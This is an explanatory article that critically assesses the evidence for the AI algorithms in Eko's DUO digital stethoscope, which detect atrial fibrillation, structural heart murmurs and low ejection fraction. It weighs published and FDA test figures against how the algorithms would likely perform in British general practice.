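Atrial fibrillation is the only abnormal rhythm that the 2020 algorithm can identify, apart from the separate warnings about a slow or fast heart rate. It does not identify atrial flutter, a related rhythm that can also cause strokes, or dangerous rhythms that start in the ventricles. News reports often describe the algorithm too broadly. Medcalf, for example, writes that the stethoscope detects "irregular heart rhythms".

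Eko's marketing has also made it unclear what an unclassified result means. Eko (2023) lists "Other" arrhythmia alongside atrial fibrillation on a slide headed "Arrhythmia Detection". This may refer to the unclassified result, which can come from another abnormal rhythm. But Eko tells users on its support page that such a result does not necessarily mean anything is wrong, and suggests better skin contact and a quieter room if it keeps appearing. A clinician can't tell from the word "unclassified" whether the patient has an abnormal rhythm or the software failed to classify a normal one.

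The 2020 test may not have measured how well the algorithm handles rhythms other than atrial fibrillation and normal sinus rhythm. If 58 of the 544 classified recordings showed atrial fibrillation, 486 did not, but the width of the confidence interval for the specificity (93.8% to 97.7%) corresponds to only about 390 recordings. Eko may have calculated specificity only from recordings of normal rhythm and left out about 100 with other abnormalities. This would be consistent with the manual, in which Eko states that it evaluated the algorithm only for atrial fibrillation and normal sinus rhythm. In that case, the false alarm rate could be higher among patients with frequent extra beats, who are common in general practice.

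### What 15 seconds can miss

Even a perfect algorithm cannot detect atrial fibrillation between episodes. Someone who has it for two hours a week is in normal rhythm for the other 166, so a recording at a random moment has a 1 in 84 chance of catching it. The GP would almost always see a correct result of "normal sinus rhythm".

Extending the recording from 15 to 30 seconds would give the algorithm more beats to analyse, but it would add very little to the chance of overlapping with an episode, because episodes often last minutes or hours. Repeating the test on different days catches far more intermittent cases. If the same person made two recordings a day for 28 days, at times unrelated to the episodes, the chance of catching at least one episode would be about 49%.

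*Cardiac Remote Monitoring Devices and Technologies* describes a study of 100 stroke patients in whom routine tests after the stroke had not found atrial fibrillation. The patients followed a similar schedule with a different handheld device, the Coala, and made extra recordings when they had symptoms. The Coala found atrial fibrillation in nine of them, on average 12.7 days after they started using it.

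Researchers who look for undiagnosed atrial fibrillation therefore often use more than one ECG. *Undertaking multi-centre randomised controlled trials in primary care* describes the English PULsE-AI trial, in which people at high risk had a twelve-lead ECG. If it showed no atrial fibrillation and they had a suitable phone or tablet, they recorded their own ECGs at home for two weeks. A GP with a DUO could also test a patient at each visit, but a few visits a year cannot replace two weeks of monitoring. The DUO is best suited to finding people who are in atrial fibrillation most or all of the time.

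### The lack of independent tests

No researchers independent of Eko appear to have published a test of the DUO's atrial fibrillation algorithm. In the TRICORDER protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues write that external studies have shown all three algorithms to be accurate, but the paper they cite for this (Chorba and colleagues, 2021) is about murmurs.

*Electrocardiogram Devices for Home Use*, a review of portable ECG recorders, includes two studies of the DUO, the London study of low ejection fraction and a study of 176 people by Bokma and colleagues. The Bokma study found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99%. However, the review lists this result under "CHD", an abbreviation for a type of heart disease rather than a rhythm, so it is unclear what the device detected. Doctors who reviewed Eko's newer CORE 500 stethoscope in *Transforming cardiology with AI* found its ECG good enough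 to show atrial fibrillation, but could not test the algorithm because they had no subscription.

Results from similar products suggest that the approach works. A pooled analysis cited in *Exploring nurse- and allied health professional-led opportunistic atrial fibrillation screening* found that AI detected atrial fibrillation on single-lead ECGs with 92.3% sensitivity and 96.2% specificity. But one product's results can vary widely between settings. In the review of portable recorders, KardiaMobile's sensitivity ranges from 97.5% in one study to 54.5% in another on a cardiology ward. Eko's test in patients from two American heart centres is therefore a weak guide to how often the DUO would miss atrial fibrillation in a British GP surgery.

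## 2020 to 2026: from hearing a murmur to flagging valve disease

The second algorithm that the FDA cleared in January 2020 analysed heart sounds and returned "murmur" or "no murmur". Doctors still had to decide whether a murmur was innocent or came from a diseased valve. Software that the FDA cleared in 2022 also makes that distinction, and in Eko's own test it caught 86% of structural murmurs. But when outside researchers checked the same software against echocardiograms, it caught only 39% of valve disease cases. Both figures can be right, because many diseased valves make no audible murmur.

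### How a murmur points to a valve

Each beat pushes roughly the same volume of blood through the aortic valve, however small the opening. If the opening shrinks from 3 square centimetres to 0.75, the blood has to travel four times as fast, perhaps at 4 metres a second instead of 1. Turbulence in this fast jet makes the murmur. Cardiologists estimate the pressure difference across the valve, in millimetres of mercury, as 4 × v², where v is the speed in metres a second. In this example, the pressure difference rises from 4 to 64.

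To work out which valve is responsible, a doctor considers when the murmur occurs, where on the chest it is loudest and how high-pitched it is. A murmur can occur during systole, when the ventricles squeeze (between the "lub" and the "dub"), or during diastole, when they fill.

Aortic stenosis (a narrowed aortic valve) and mitral regurgitation (a leaking mitral valve) both cause murmurs in systole, but the murmurs usually sound different. In aortic stenosis, the murmur gets louder until the ventricle is ejecting blood fastest, then fades before the "dub". It often spreads to the neck, in the direction of blood flow. In mitral regurgitation, blood leaks back into the left atrium for as long as the ventricle squeezes, so the murmur tends to be steady and last throughout systole. It often spreads towards the left armpit.

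A murmur's pitch depends partly on how fast the blood flows. When the left ventricle contracts, its pressure is about 100 millimetres of mercury higher than the left atrium's, so blood flows back through a leaky mitral valve at about 5 metres a second and makes a high-pitched, blowing sound. If the valve is narrowed, a pressure difference of 10 millimetres of mercury drives blood through it at only 1.6 metres a second as the ventricle fills, which makes a low rumble.

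| Valve disease | Timing | Where it is usually loudest | Typical sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | Systole | Upper right edge of the breastbone | Harsh, swells and fades |
| Mitral regurgitation | Systole | Tip of the heart | High-pitched, steady |
| Aortic regurgitation | Diastole | Left edge of the breastbone | High-pitched, fades |
| Mitral stenosis | Diastole | Tip of the heart | Low rumble |

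Innocent murmurs are usually soft and short and occur in systole. A murmur in diastole therefore nearly always needs an echocardiogram, while one in systole is harder to judge.

### The first network: murmur or no murmur

In Eko's test, the 2020 algorithm had a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 87.8%, according to the FDA record on Innolitics. The test used recordings from both the CORE and the DUO. The patients were visiting a hospital or heart clinic for an echocardiogram, so obvious murmurs were probably more common among them than among GP patients.

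The murmur algorithm, like the one for atrial fibrillation, is probably a convolutional neural network. The sliding filters that can pick out a QRS complex on an ECG also work on sound. At 4,000 samples a second, a 200-hertz vibration repeats every 20 samples, so a filter whose weights rise and fall over 20 samples responds strongly to it. A later layer can learn to respond when that vibration fills the gap between the two heart sounds.

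Chorba and colleagues described Eko's murmur detection algorithm in *Deep Learning Algorithm for Automated Cardiac Murmur Detection via a Digital Stethoscope Platform* (2021). It was trained to predict what cardiologists would hear in a recording. McDonald, Gales and colleagues reported in *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening* (2026) that the algorithm caught 93% of cases of aortic stenosis that were at least moderate to severe, but only 66% of equally serious cases of mitral regurgitation.

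McDonald and colleagues argue that an algorithm trained on cardiologists' labels is unlikely to outperform an expert and will not learn to use sounds the human ear misses. It could still outperform most GPs, who have less practice at listening to hearts than cardiologists do. It also gives the same answer each time it analyses the same recording, whereas a tired doctor may not.

Eko's comparison with GPs is misleading, however. Its white paper sets the network's 87.6% sensitivity beside 43% for GPs, a figure from a 2017 study by Gardezi and colleagues. But the GPs had to detect significant valve disease, including any cases without a murmur, whereas the network only had to detect murmurs.

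### The 2022 software, step by step

The newer program, Eko Murmur Analysis Software, works with both the CORE and the DUO. The FDA cleared it for children as well as adults. It has four parts, according to Innolitics' *Eko Murmur Analysis Software (EMAS)* (2022).

The first part is the sound-quality check, and a recording that fails it gets no finding.

The second part locates the first and second heart sounds to separate systole from diastole. On 299 recordings that cardiologists had marked by hand, it found 96.2% of the first sounds and 92.3% of the second. In a 15-second recording with 18 beats, it would miss about one first sound and one or two second sounds, which matters little if the murmur repeats on every beat.

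The third part classifies the recording as having no murmur, an innocent murmur or a structural murmur. If it finds either kind of murmur, the fourth part determines whether the murmur occurs in systole or diastole.

The app shows the results beside an averaged waveform with the murmur highlighted, according to Eko Health's *Eko Murmur Analysis Software User Manual* (2023). The software does not identify which valve is diseased or how severely, so the doctor has to determine both, usually with an echocardiogram.

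Eko has tested its software's ability to time murmurs much less thoroughly than its ability to detect them. The software identified murmurs in diastole with a sensitivity of 80.8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 60.6% to 100%, which corresponds to only about 15 recordings. It is therefore unclear how reliably the software would time the murmurs caused by leaking aortic valves and narrowed mitral valves, both of which occur in diastole.

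### What Eko's test measured

*Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Murmurs Associated With Structural Heart Disease* (Prince and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eko developed the software on more than 15,000 heart sound recordings. The test set had about 2,380 recordings from 615 other people, aged from under 1 to 95. Several cardiologists listened to each recording without knowing anything about the patient, and Eko then paired their judgements with an echocardiogram.

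The software detected 85.6% of the structural murmurs and correctly classed 84.4% of the other recordings as negative. Those other recordings had either an innocent murmur or no murmur, so these figures do not measure how well the software tells the two apart.

It did better in adults, with a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 90.6%, compared with 82.0% and 82.9% in people aged 18 or under. The adult figures are more relevant to the TRICORDER trial, which took place in practices that care for adults. Both overall figures are closer to those for children, so if the age groups came from the same recordings as the overall result, only about 30% of those recordings were from adults. Eko's test of the 2025 successor also included 615 people, and found a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 86.0%. But Innolitics' *Eko Foundation Analysis Software with Transformers (EFAST)* lists 71.5%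 of them as adults, so either the two test sets differ or one record is wrong.

Eko had recorded race for only 45% of the 615 people, and 98% of that group were white.

The software detected loud murmurs much more easily than faint ones. Prince and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.9% for clearly audible murmurs in adults. According to Eko Health, sensitivity was 88% when the cardiologists agreed, but 25% when they disagreed and an extra one had to decide. The overall sensitivity of 85.6% implies that only about 4% of the structural murmurs were disputed. If faint murmurs are more common in general practice than they were in this test, the software would miss more murmurs there.

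Prince and colleagues also asked ten clinicians to judge some of the recordings. The clinicians were right 77.9% of the time on average, and the algorithm was right 84.7% of the time. This improvement is useful but small compared with the difference between loud and faint murmurs. The clinicians had only the sound, whereas a GP also knows the patient's age, symptoms and history and can move the stethoscope around the chest.

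If 20% of adult recordings contain a structural murmur, as Eko's manual assumes, 70.6% of the software's positive results would be correct. The manual's table lists this positive predictive value, but the text below the table gives it as 60%. The table is right, because among 1,000 such recordings the software would flag about 180 of the 200 with a structural murmur and 75 of the other 800. But 20% is probably too high for ordinary GP visits. If 5% of recordings had a structural murmur, about one in three positive results would be correct.

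### Diseased valves without a murmur

A diseased valve can be silent for reasons other than a weak ventricle. A leak may be too small to make much noise, and body fat or lung disease can muffle a murmur before it reaches the chest wall. Eko Health states in the manual that the software will not detect heart conditions that do not cause murmurs.

Disease that produces no audible murmur has little effect on Eko's results, because a recording counted as positive only if it contained a structural murmur. If the cardiologists heard nothing, a "no murmur" result from the software would presumably count as correct, even if the echocardiogram showed a leaking valve.

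*External evaluation of a commercial artificial intelligence-augmented digital auscultation platform* (Roquemen-Echeverri et al., 2025) used the echocardiogram alone as the reference. The researchers recorded heart sounds from 1,029 people at an academic medical centre with the CORE and the DUO, at the four standard positions, just before each person's echocardiogram. The 2022 software rated 79% of the 4,081 recordings as good enough to analyse. Its specificity was 82.3%, close to Eko's figure, but its sensitivity for valve disease was 39.3%.

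That figure seems to count recordings rather than patients. The confidence intervals correspond to about 2,200 recordings from people with valve disease and 1,100 from people without it, roughly the total number of usable recordings. If so, when a murmur was audible at only one of the four positions, the recordings from the other three would count as misses. A doctor who recorded all four positions and acted on any positive result would catch more patients but also raise more false alarms. The share with valve disease, about two thirds, also suggests that the researchers included mild cases, which are often silent and rarely need treatment.

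Silent recordings could explain the whole gap between this study and Eko's test. Suppose the software flags 85.6% of recordings with an audible structural murmur and 15.6% of those without one, as in Eko's test. If a share *a* of the recordings from people with valve disease contain an audible murmur, the sensitivity for valve disease is:

0.856 × *a* + 0.156 × (1 − *a*)

This equals 39.3% when *a* is about 0.34, so the two results would be consistent if about a third of the recordings from people with valve disease contained an audible murmur. The software may also have worked less well in a new hospital, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

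The results for serious disease are more encouraging. For cases that were moderate to severe or worse, Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues found the following sensitivities:

| Valve disease | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | 88.9% |
| Aortic regurgitation | 75.0% |
| Mitral regurgitation | 63.3% |
| Mitral stenosis | 62.5% |

The figures for aortic stenosis and mitral regurgitation are close to those Chorba and colleagues reported for the earlier algorithm. The software therefore seems reasonably good at finding serious aortic stenosis, but misses more than a third of cases of serious mitral regurgitation. The numbers may still change, since the same journal later published *Reply to* (2025), part of an exchange about a correction to the study.

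Doctors also miss silent disease. The review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* reports that GPs detect significant valve disease with a sensitivity of only 44%, and that cardiologists who listen to recordings do little better. Results vary widely between studies, and Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, cite a range of 16% to 91% for the sensitivity of listening for murmurs.

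One possible solution is to train the algorithm to predict echocardiogram results instead of cardiologists' opinions. McDonald and colleagues did this with heart sound recordings from 1,767 patients in Britain. They counted a valve as significantly diseased if it was at least mildly narrowed or at least moderately leaky. On 263 patients kept out of training, their network had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 82%. Fourteen GPs who listened to the same recordings, with their answers combined by majority vote, scored 62% and 64%.

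Their network caught 98% of severe aortic stenosis and 94% of severe mitral regurgitation, although the second figure comes from only 17 patients. It did much worse on moderate mitral regurgitation, catching 75% of the 36 cases in the test set and only 50% of 176 cases when the researchers repeatedly held back part of the training set for testing. Better labels are therefore not enough to make detection of moderate regurgitation reliable, perhaps because some moderate leaks change the heart's sound too little.

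### Twelve cases against six in primary care

Most of these tests involved many hospital patients. In *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening*, Rancier and colleagues (2026) studied 357 American primary care patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. Each patient's usual clinician listened with an ordinary stethoscope. A study coordinator then recorded the patient with a digital stethoscope, and software analysed the recording. Every patient also had an echocardiogram.

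The software had a sensitivity of 92.3%, compared with 46.2% for the clinicians, but a lower specificity, 86.9% compared with 95.6%. These sensitivities correspond to 13 patients with moderate or severe valve disease and an audible murmur. If the other 344 all counted as negative, the results were:

| | Clinician with an ordinary stethoscope | Digital stethoscope with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 13 | 6 | 12 |
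| False alarms, of 344 | 15 | 45 |
| Share of flagged patients who were true cases | 29% | 21% |

The software therefore found six more cases but raised 30 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile, since an echocardiogram is painless and serious valve disease can be fatal. But each false alarm uses an appointment that another patient may be waiting for.

With only 13 cases, the sensitivities are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 13 runs from about 64% to almost 100%, and for 6 out of 13 from about 19% to 75%. The European Society of Cardiology (2026), whose journal published the study, announced that the device "more than doubled" the detection of valve disease, although the number of cases detected exactly doubled, from 6 to 12. All the patients came from three clinics in one area.

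The study also compared coordinators, whose job was to make a good recording, with clinicians, who had to run a normal appointment. In practice the same busy clinician would do both, and might make worse recordings or forget to make them. But a clinician can also combine the software's result with what they hear, which the study did not test.

The 92.3% excludes silent disease, because a case had to have both valve disease on the echocardiogram and an audible murmur. Measured against the echocardiogram alone, the figure would be lower. If another 13 patients had moderate or severe disease without a murmur, and the software flagged two of them by chance, it would have found 14 of 26 cases, or 54%. There could be many silent cases. The 13 audible cases were 3.6% of the patients, whereas Abbaoui and colleagues cite a screening study in which 8.2% of Americans aged 65 to 85 had moderate or severe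 valve disease. Age probably explains some of that difference, since valve disease becomes more common as people get older.

### The version and position in the TRICORDER trial

In their protocol for the TRICORDER trial, Kelshiker and colleagues do not specify which version of the murmur software the stethoscopes would use. It was probably the 2022 version, which was already available in the United States and works with the DUO. The 2020 algorithm flagged innocent murmurs as well as structural ones, so a GP using it who referred every positive result would send more healthy people for echocardiograms.

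The trial also used the software differently from how Eko Health recommends. Eko tells doctors to analyse recordings from all the standard listening positions before deciding whether to refer a patient, but the trial's training session for clinicians demonstrated a single "spot check" at the pulmonary position.

McDonald and colleagues tested how much a single position loses with their own network, keeping the specificity at 82% throughout:

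| Recordings used | Significant aortic stenosis caught | Significant mitral regurgitation caught |
|---|---|---|
| All four positions | 93% | 84% |
| Lower left edge of the breastbone only | 75% | 64% |
| Pulmonary position only | 68% | 60% |

Eko's software uses a different algorithm, so it might lose more or less than this, but it would probably also miss cases that a recording at another position would catch. A GP could make extra recordings when a patient's symptoms suggest valve disease, though this would lengthen the examination.

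## 2019 to 2025: detecting a weakly pumping heart

The DUO's third algorithm looks for a low ejection fraction. A cardiologist can check the other two algorithms' results by reading the ECG or listening to the sound, but every positive result from this one needs an echocardiogram to confirm it. In a test on 2,960 American patients, the algorithm flagged 77.5% of those with a low ejection fraction and 21.7% of those without one. If a GP used it on a group in which 2% had the condition, only about 7% of the flagged patients would have it.

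### Labels from an ultrasound scan

Cardiologists can label ECGs to train a network to recognise atrial fibrillation, but they can't label them for ejection fraction, so researchers at the Mayo Clinic took those labels from echocardiograms. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), Attia and colleagues matched twelve-lead ECGs with echocardiograms of the same patients. They trained a convolutional neural network on 35,970 of these pairs to predict from the ECG alone whether the echocardiogram had shown a weak ventricle.

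This let the network learn patterns that cardiologists had never noticed, the same advantage that McDonald and colleagues later sought for heart sounds.

The Mayo team first set the cutoff at an ejection fraction of 35%. At that level, the network had an AUROC of 0.93 and, according to Bachtiger and colleagues, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. It did less well in a Russian population, with a sensitivity of 80.8%, a specificity of 67.3% and an AUROC of 0.82.

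Mayo also tested the twelve-lead version in a randomised trial of 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients, described in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023). Doctors with access to the algorithm diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or lower in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for the other doctors, or one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The two groups ordered echocardiograms at similar rates, so the algorithm seems to have helped doctors choose the right patients to scan. But these were Mayo's own practices, and the doctors had full twelve-lead ECGs.

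### From twelve leads to one

For the stethoscope, Mayo split each twelve-lead ECG into twelve traces and retrained a similar network on them one at a time. Each trace kept the label from the patient's echocardiogram, so 35,970 ECGs could supply 431,640 examples.

Guo, Pressman and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* that the developers did not give the network the lead each trace came from. This makes the task harder because a healthy QRS complex usually points up in lead II and down in aVR, a lead that measures towards the right shoulder. A network given the lead could treat a downward spike as normal in aVR and suspicious in lead II. Without it, the network has to rely more on features that change little with direction, such as the width of the QRS complex. The developers wanted this because the angle of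 a stethoscope varies from one use to the next.

Using one ECG lead instead of twelve may reduce accuracy only slightly. HealthDay's *AI Can Accurately Detect Left Ventricular Dysfunction From Electrocardiograms* reports on a different pair of models, which Karabayir and colleagues developed and tested on nearly 1.08 million ECGs. For an ejection fraction below 40%, the AUROC was 0.90 with twelve leads and 0.89 with one. The difference was larger for heart failure with a preserved ejection fraction, where the AUROC was 0.80 with twelve leads and 0.75 with one. However, these traces came from standard ECGs, not from two electrodes a few centimetres apart on the chest.

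### The London study

Bachtiger and colleagues tested the single-lead version at seven NHS sites in London between February and May 2021. They invited any adult having an echocardiogram as an outpatient or inpatient, and 1,050 took part. Their average age was 62, and 41% were not white, compared with under 10% in earlier outside tests of Mayo's algorithm. Operators recorded each patient lying down, within 24 hours of the echocardiogram and without knowing its result.

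Of the 1,050 patients, 105 had a low ejection fraction. The algorithm was most accurate at the pulmonary position, which had also produced the most usable ECGs:

| Position | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary | 0.85 | 84.8% | 69.5% |
| Handheld | 0.79 | 81.4% | 60.1% |
| Tricuspid | 0.78 | 81.9% | 55.2% |
| Mitral | 0.78 | 81.4% | 58.4% |
| Aortic | 0.75 | 81.9% | 53.3% |

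The sensitivities are similar because the researchers set a separate cutoff for each position to keep sensitivity above 81%. But at the aortic position, the algorithm falsely flagged 47% of the patients without a low ejection fraction, compared with 30% at the pulmonary position, a few centimetres across the breastbone. So the network's results still depended on where and how the clinician held the device, even though the researchers withheld the lead from it.

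For patients with a usable ECG at the pulmonary position, the researchers also reported a second, higher cutoff, which gave a very different balance:

| Cutoff score | Cases flagged, of 99 | False alarms, of 880 | Share of flagged patients who were true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.341 | 84 | 268 | 24% |
| 0.443 | 71 | about 119 | 37% |

The lower cutoff found 13 more cases and raised about 150 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed case is and how many echocardiograms a hospital can spare.

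Both cutoffs make the algorithm look a little more accurate than it is, because the researchers chose them after seeing the London results. A cutoff that works best for one group of patients will usually do slightly worse on the next. The AUROC does not have this problem, and its 95% confidence interval was fairly narrow (0.81 to 0.89).

Accuracy did not differ significantly by age, sex or ethnicity. But the researchers could not tell how many of the 105 patients were new cases, because they lacked full access to earlier health records. Forty of the 105 had already had a heart attack, so many had probably had their hearts scanned before.

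### Two recordings instead of one

The researchers also combined the pulmonary and handheld recordings. In one method, they counted a patient as positive if either recording scored above a cutoff. This flagged 67 of 81 cases and 157 of 783 other patients. Sensitivity was close to that of the pulmonary position alone, but specificity rose to 79.9%.

A second method worked better. The researchers used 60% of the patients to fit a formula that weighted the two scores, then tested it on the other 40%. It found 34 of 37 cases (92%), with 61 false alarms among 309 other patients, and its AUROC was 0.91. With only 37 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 78% to 98%. The researchers tried several types of formula and reported the best.

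The improvement makes sense, because two directions reveal more about the heart's electrical activity than one. But only 864 of the 1,050 patients had usable recordings at both positions. A GP would also have to hand the stethoscope to the patient for a second recording. The later version that Guo and colleagues tested still used only one recording.

### Three networks and an average

The London version ignored the heart sounds. Eko's later version uses three networks, which analyse the ECG, the sound, and the two together.

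The ECG network was originally Mayo's. Guo and colleagues write that it was trained on 44,959 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, while the London paper gives 35,970. The larger number may include pairs that Mayo held back to check the network during development. Eko then adjusted this network and built the other two using 18,999 recordings of sound and ECG from 1,852 people, all of whom had an echocardiogram within 30 days. The 44,959 pairs and 18,999 recordings total about 64,000, so it is unclear how Eko reached the figure of more than 100,000 pairs in its 2024 press release.

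Each network produces a probability that the ejection fraction is low. The software averages the three and compares the result with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.50 (Guo and colleagues do not publish the real one) and a patient's three probabilities are 0.55 from the ECG, 0.30 from the sound and 0.50 from both together. The average is 0.45, so the app reports a normal ejection fraction.

A poor signal can change the result. If the ECG fails the quality check, the app gives no result, however clear the sound is. If only the sound fails, as it could in a noisy consulting room, the software uses the ECG network alone. The patient in the example would then score 0.55 and, at the same cutoff, get a "yes".

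Sound is the weaker of the two signals. Eko engineers tested newer types of network in *Foundation models for cardiovascular disease detection via biosignals from digital stethoscopes* (Mathew, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024). Guo and colleagues cite AUROCs from that work of 0.78 for sound alone and 0.80 for a single-lead ECG alone. Mathew and colleagues expect a network that receives both signals to learn the delay between the heart's electrical activity and its mechanical response.

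Eko set the cutoff on a separate group of patients, choosing the value with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Using a separate group is fairer than choosing the cutoff on the test patients, but maximizing the sum gives equal weight to a percentage point of each. In a group of 1,000 people with 20 cases, an extra point of sensitivity finds an average of 0.2 more cases, while an extra point of specificity avoids about ten false alarms.

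### The test on 2,960 Americans

Guo and colleagues tested the combined version on outpatients at four American health care networks between October 2020 and May 2022. Every patient was due for an echocardiogram, most often because of breathlessness. With the patient sitting up, the operator held the DUO diagonally over the breastbone, pointing towards the left hip, and made one 15-second recording. Nine of the paper's 17 authors worked for Eko and held shares in it. They developed the algorithm and analysed the data.

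| | London | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Signals used | ECG | ECG and sound |
| Patients | 1,050 | 2,960 |
| Low ejection fraction | 105 (10%) | 210 (7%) |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 84.8% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 69.5% | 78.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 20.3% |

Adding sound did not raise the AUROC above the London figure. The comparison is rough because some of the London patients were sick enough to be in hospital, and their weak hearts may have been easier to detect. In a better comparison, Guo and colleagues report that the combined version beat an ECG-only model on the same American patients, but the gain from sound still looks modest.

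The negative predictive value was 98.0%, but clearing everyone would have scored 93%.

Patients with a low ejection fraction were more likely to have unusable ECG recordings. The paper's percentages imply that 32 of these 210 patients (15%) had no usable ECG, compared with 9% of the other patients. The algorithm flagged 138 of the remaining 178, so its sensitivity across all 210 was 66%.

Including patients with pacemakers also distorts the result. According to the paper's subgroup figures, they make up 63 of the 178 cases with a usable ECG, and the algorithm flagged 55 of them. It flagged 83 of the other 115 cases, or 72%. The 72% figure is more relevant to GPs because Eko's manual excludes patients with pacemakers. Leaving these patients out raises the specificity to 81%.

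Of the 210 patients with a low ejection fraction, 116 already had a diagnosis of heart muscle disease or heart failure. Guo and colleagues do not report how well the algorithm did on the other 94, who most resemble the patients a GP hopes to find.

Sensitivity was 72.2% in Black patients and 81.7% in white patients. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance. But Black patients made up only 3.5% of the people whose recordings Eko used to adjust the networks, compared with a quarter of the patients in the American test.

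### The FDA's larger test is mostly the same one

The FDA's summary of the tool, on Innolitics, reports a sensitivity of 74.7% and a specificity of 77.5% in a test on 3,456 people. Of these, 496 came from one site in India and 2,960 from four American sites. The American patients are almost certainly the same ones as in Guo and colleagues' paper, because the number in each racial group matches, so their results don't independently confirm that paper's findings.

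If the American results are the same in both documents, subtracting them leaves a sensitivity and a specificity of about 71% each for the Indian patients. The algorithm would have flagged roughly 84 of 119 cases in India and wrongly flagged about 100 of the 346 other patients with usable recordings. The drop could be partly chance, but Mayo's twelve-lead version had a similar drop in Russia.

The FDA's totals also imply that only about 20 of the 496 Indian patients were women. Either the site recruited almost entirely men or one of the counts is wrong.

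### Fifteen cases among 229 flags

Everyone in these tests was having an echocardiogram anyway, so the results overstate how often a flag would be right in general practice. Suppose GPs test 1,000 people, 20 of whom have a low ejection fraction. Based on the American figures for sensitivity and specificity, the algorithm would flag 15 or 16 of the 20, along with about 213 (21.7%) of the other 980.

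| Share of patients with a low ejection fraction | Cases flagged, per 1,000 tested | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of flagged patients who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 or 16 | 4 or 5 | 213 | 7% |
| 7% | 54 | 16 | 202 | 21% |
| 20% | 155 | 45 | 174 | 47% |

In the first group, a flag still raises the chance of a low ejection fraction from 2% to 7%. Finding one case would take about 15 echocardiograms if only flagged patients were scanned, compared with 50 if everyone were. A GP could reduce the number further by ordering the NT-proBNP blood test first.

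A negative result lowers the chance from 2% to about 0.6%, which is reassuring for someone with no symptoms. It is much less reassuring for a breathless patient with swollen ankles, whose chance was higher to begin with.

### Better results in Ghana and Nigeria

*Evaluation of the DAMSUN-HF trial* (Abramov, Cheema and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in Ghana in which the algorithm did much better. The study recruited 115 adults with breathlessness or swelling. Of those who then had an echocardiogram, 64 had a low ejection fraction, and the algorithm flagged 62 of them (97%). It also wrongly flagged 11 other patients, for a specificity of 76%. Of all the patients it flagged, 85% had a low ejection fraction.

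About 85% of the flags were correct, mostly because some 59% of the patients had a low ejection fraction. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 8% would be correct in a group where 2% had one. The severity of the patients' illness probably also explains the very high sensitivity. Most had severe symptoms and 38% already had a diagnosis of heart failure, so their hearts may have been weak enough to leave obvious signs in the recording.

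Abramov and colleagues conclude that the study supports using the stethoscope to decide which sick patients need a scan soonest, rather than to screen people who seem well. They also warn that a negative result could falsely reassure a doctor whose patient has another serious problem, such as valve disease. Scanning the most urgent patients first is still valuable where echocardiograms are scarce. Abramov and colleagues put the price of the device and its software at several hundred euros per unit, which may be an obstacle.

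In Nigeria, Adedinsewo and colleagues ran a randomised trial among pregnant women and new mothers, who can develop a dangerous weakness of the heart muscle. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues report that screening with an AI stethoscope found twice as many cases as usual care. Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 for detecting an ejection fraction below 50% and 0.99 for one below 40%.

Screening with the twelve-lead version in the same trial did not significantly increase diagnoses, although it used far more ECG data. Guo and colleagues suggest that the difference in cutoffs explains this. The trial counted any ejection fraction below 50% as a case, while the twelve-lead version screened for 35% or lower.

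The trial provides good evidence that the stethoscope can find disease that routine care misses. It probably provides little evidence about accuracy in older British patients, because women of childbearing age seldom have the pacemakers, past heart attacks and electrical faults that make an ECG look abnormal for reasons other than weak pumping.

### Who gets a false alarm

Those electrical faults account for many of the false alarms in the American test. The most important is left bundle branch block. Normally, the electrical impulse travels down two branches of fast-conducting fibres and reaches both ventricles at almost the same time. If the left branch fails, the impulse crosses slowly from the right ventricle through ordinary muscle, and the QRS complex widens to more than 120 milliseconds. Many pacemakers have a similar effect because they stimulate the right ventricle first.

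Guo and colleagues broke down the 2,506 patients who had a usable ECG and an ejection fraction above 40%. Some belong to several of these groups:

| Group | Cleared | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRS complex of normal width | 1,716 | 277 | 14% |
| Wide QRS complex | 247 | 266 | 52% |
| Left bundle branch block | 29 | 74 | 72% |
| Pacemaker | 72 | 103 | 59% |
| Permanent atrial fibrillation | 26 | 26 | 50% |
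| Ejection fraction of 41% to 49% | 133 | 131 | 50% |

For a patient with left bundle branch block, a positive result adds very little information. About 24% of these patients had a low ejection fraction, compared with 30% of those the algorithm flagged. A negative result was more useful, since only 2 of the 31 patients who received one had a low ejection fraction. A GP who already knows about the block would do better to order an echocardiogram without making a recording.

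Specificity also fell with age. It was 87% in people aged 31 to 50 and 71% in those over 70. Older people are more likely to have electrical faults, and GPs suspect heart failure most often in this group.

The 131 false alarms in patients with an ejection fraction of 41% to 49% are not really mistakes, because these hearts pump less strongly than normal and a doctor would want to know. Bachtiger and colleagues make the same point about London, writing that false alarms occurred most frequently in this range. That is true of the rate but could mislead, because far more patients had a normal ejection fraction, and most of the false alarms came from them. In London, only 47 of the 268 false alarms came from patients at 41% to 50%. In the American test, about three quarters came from patients at 50% or above.

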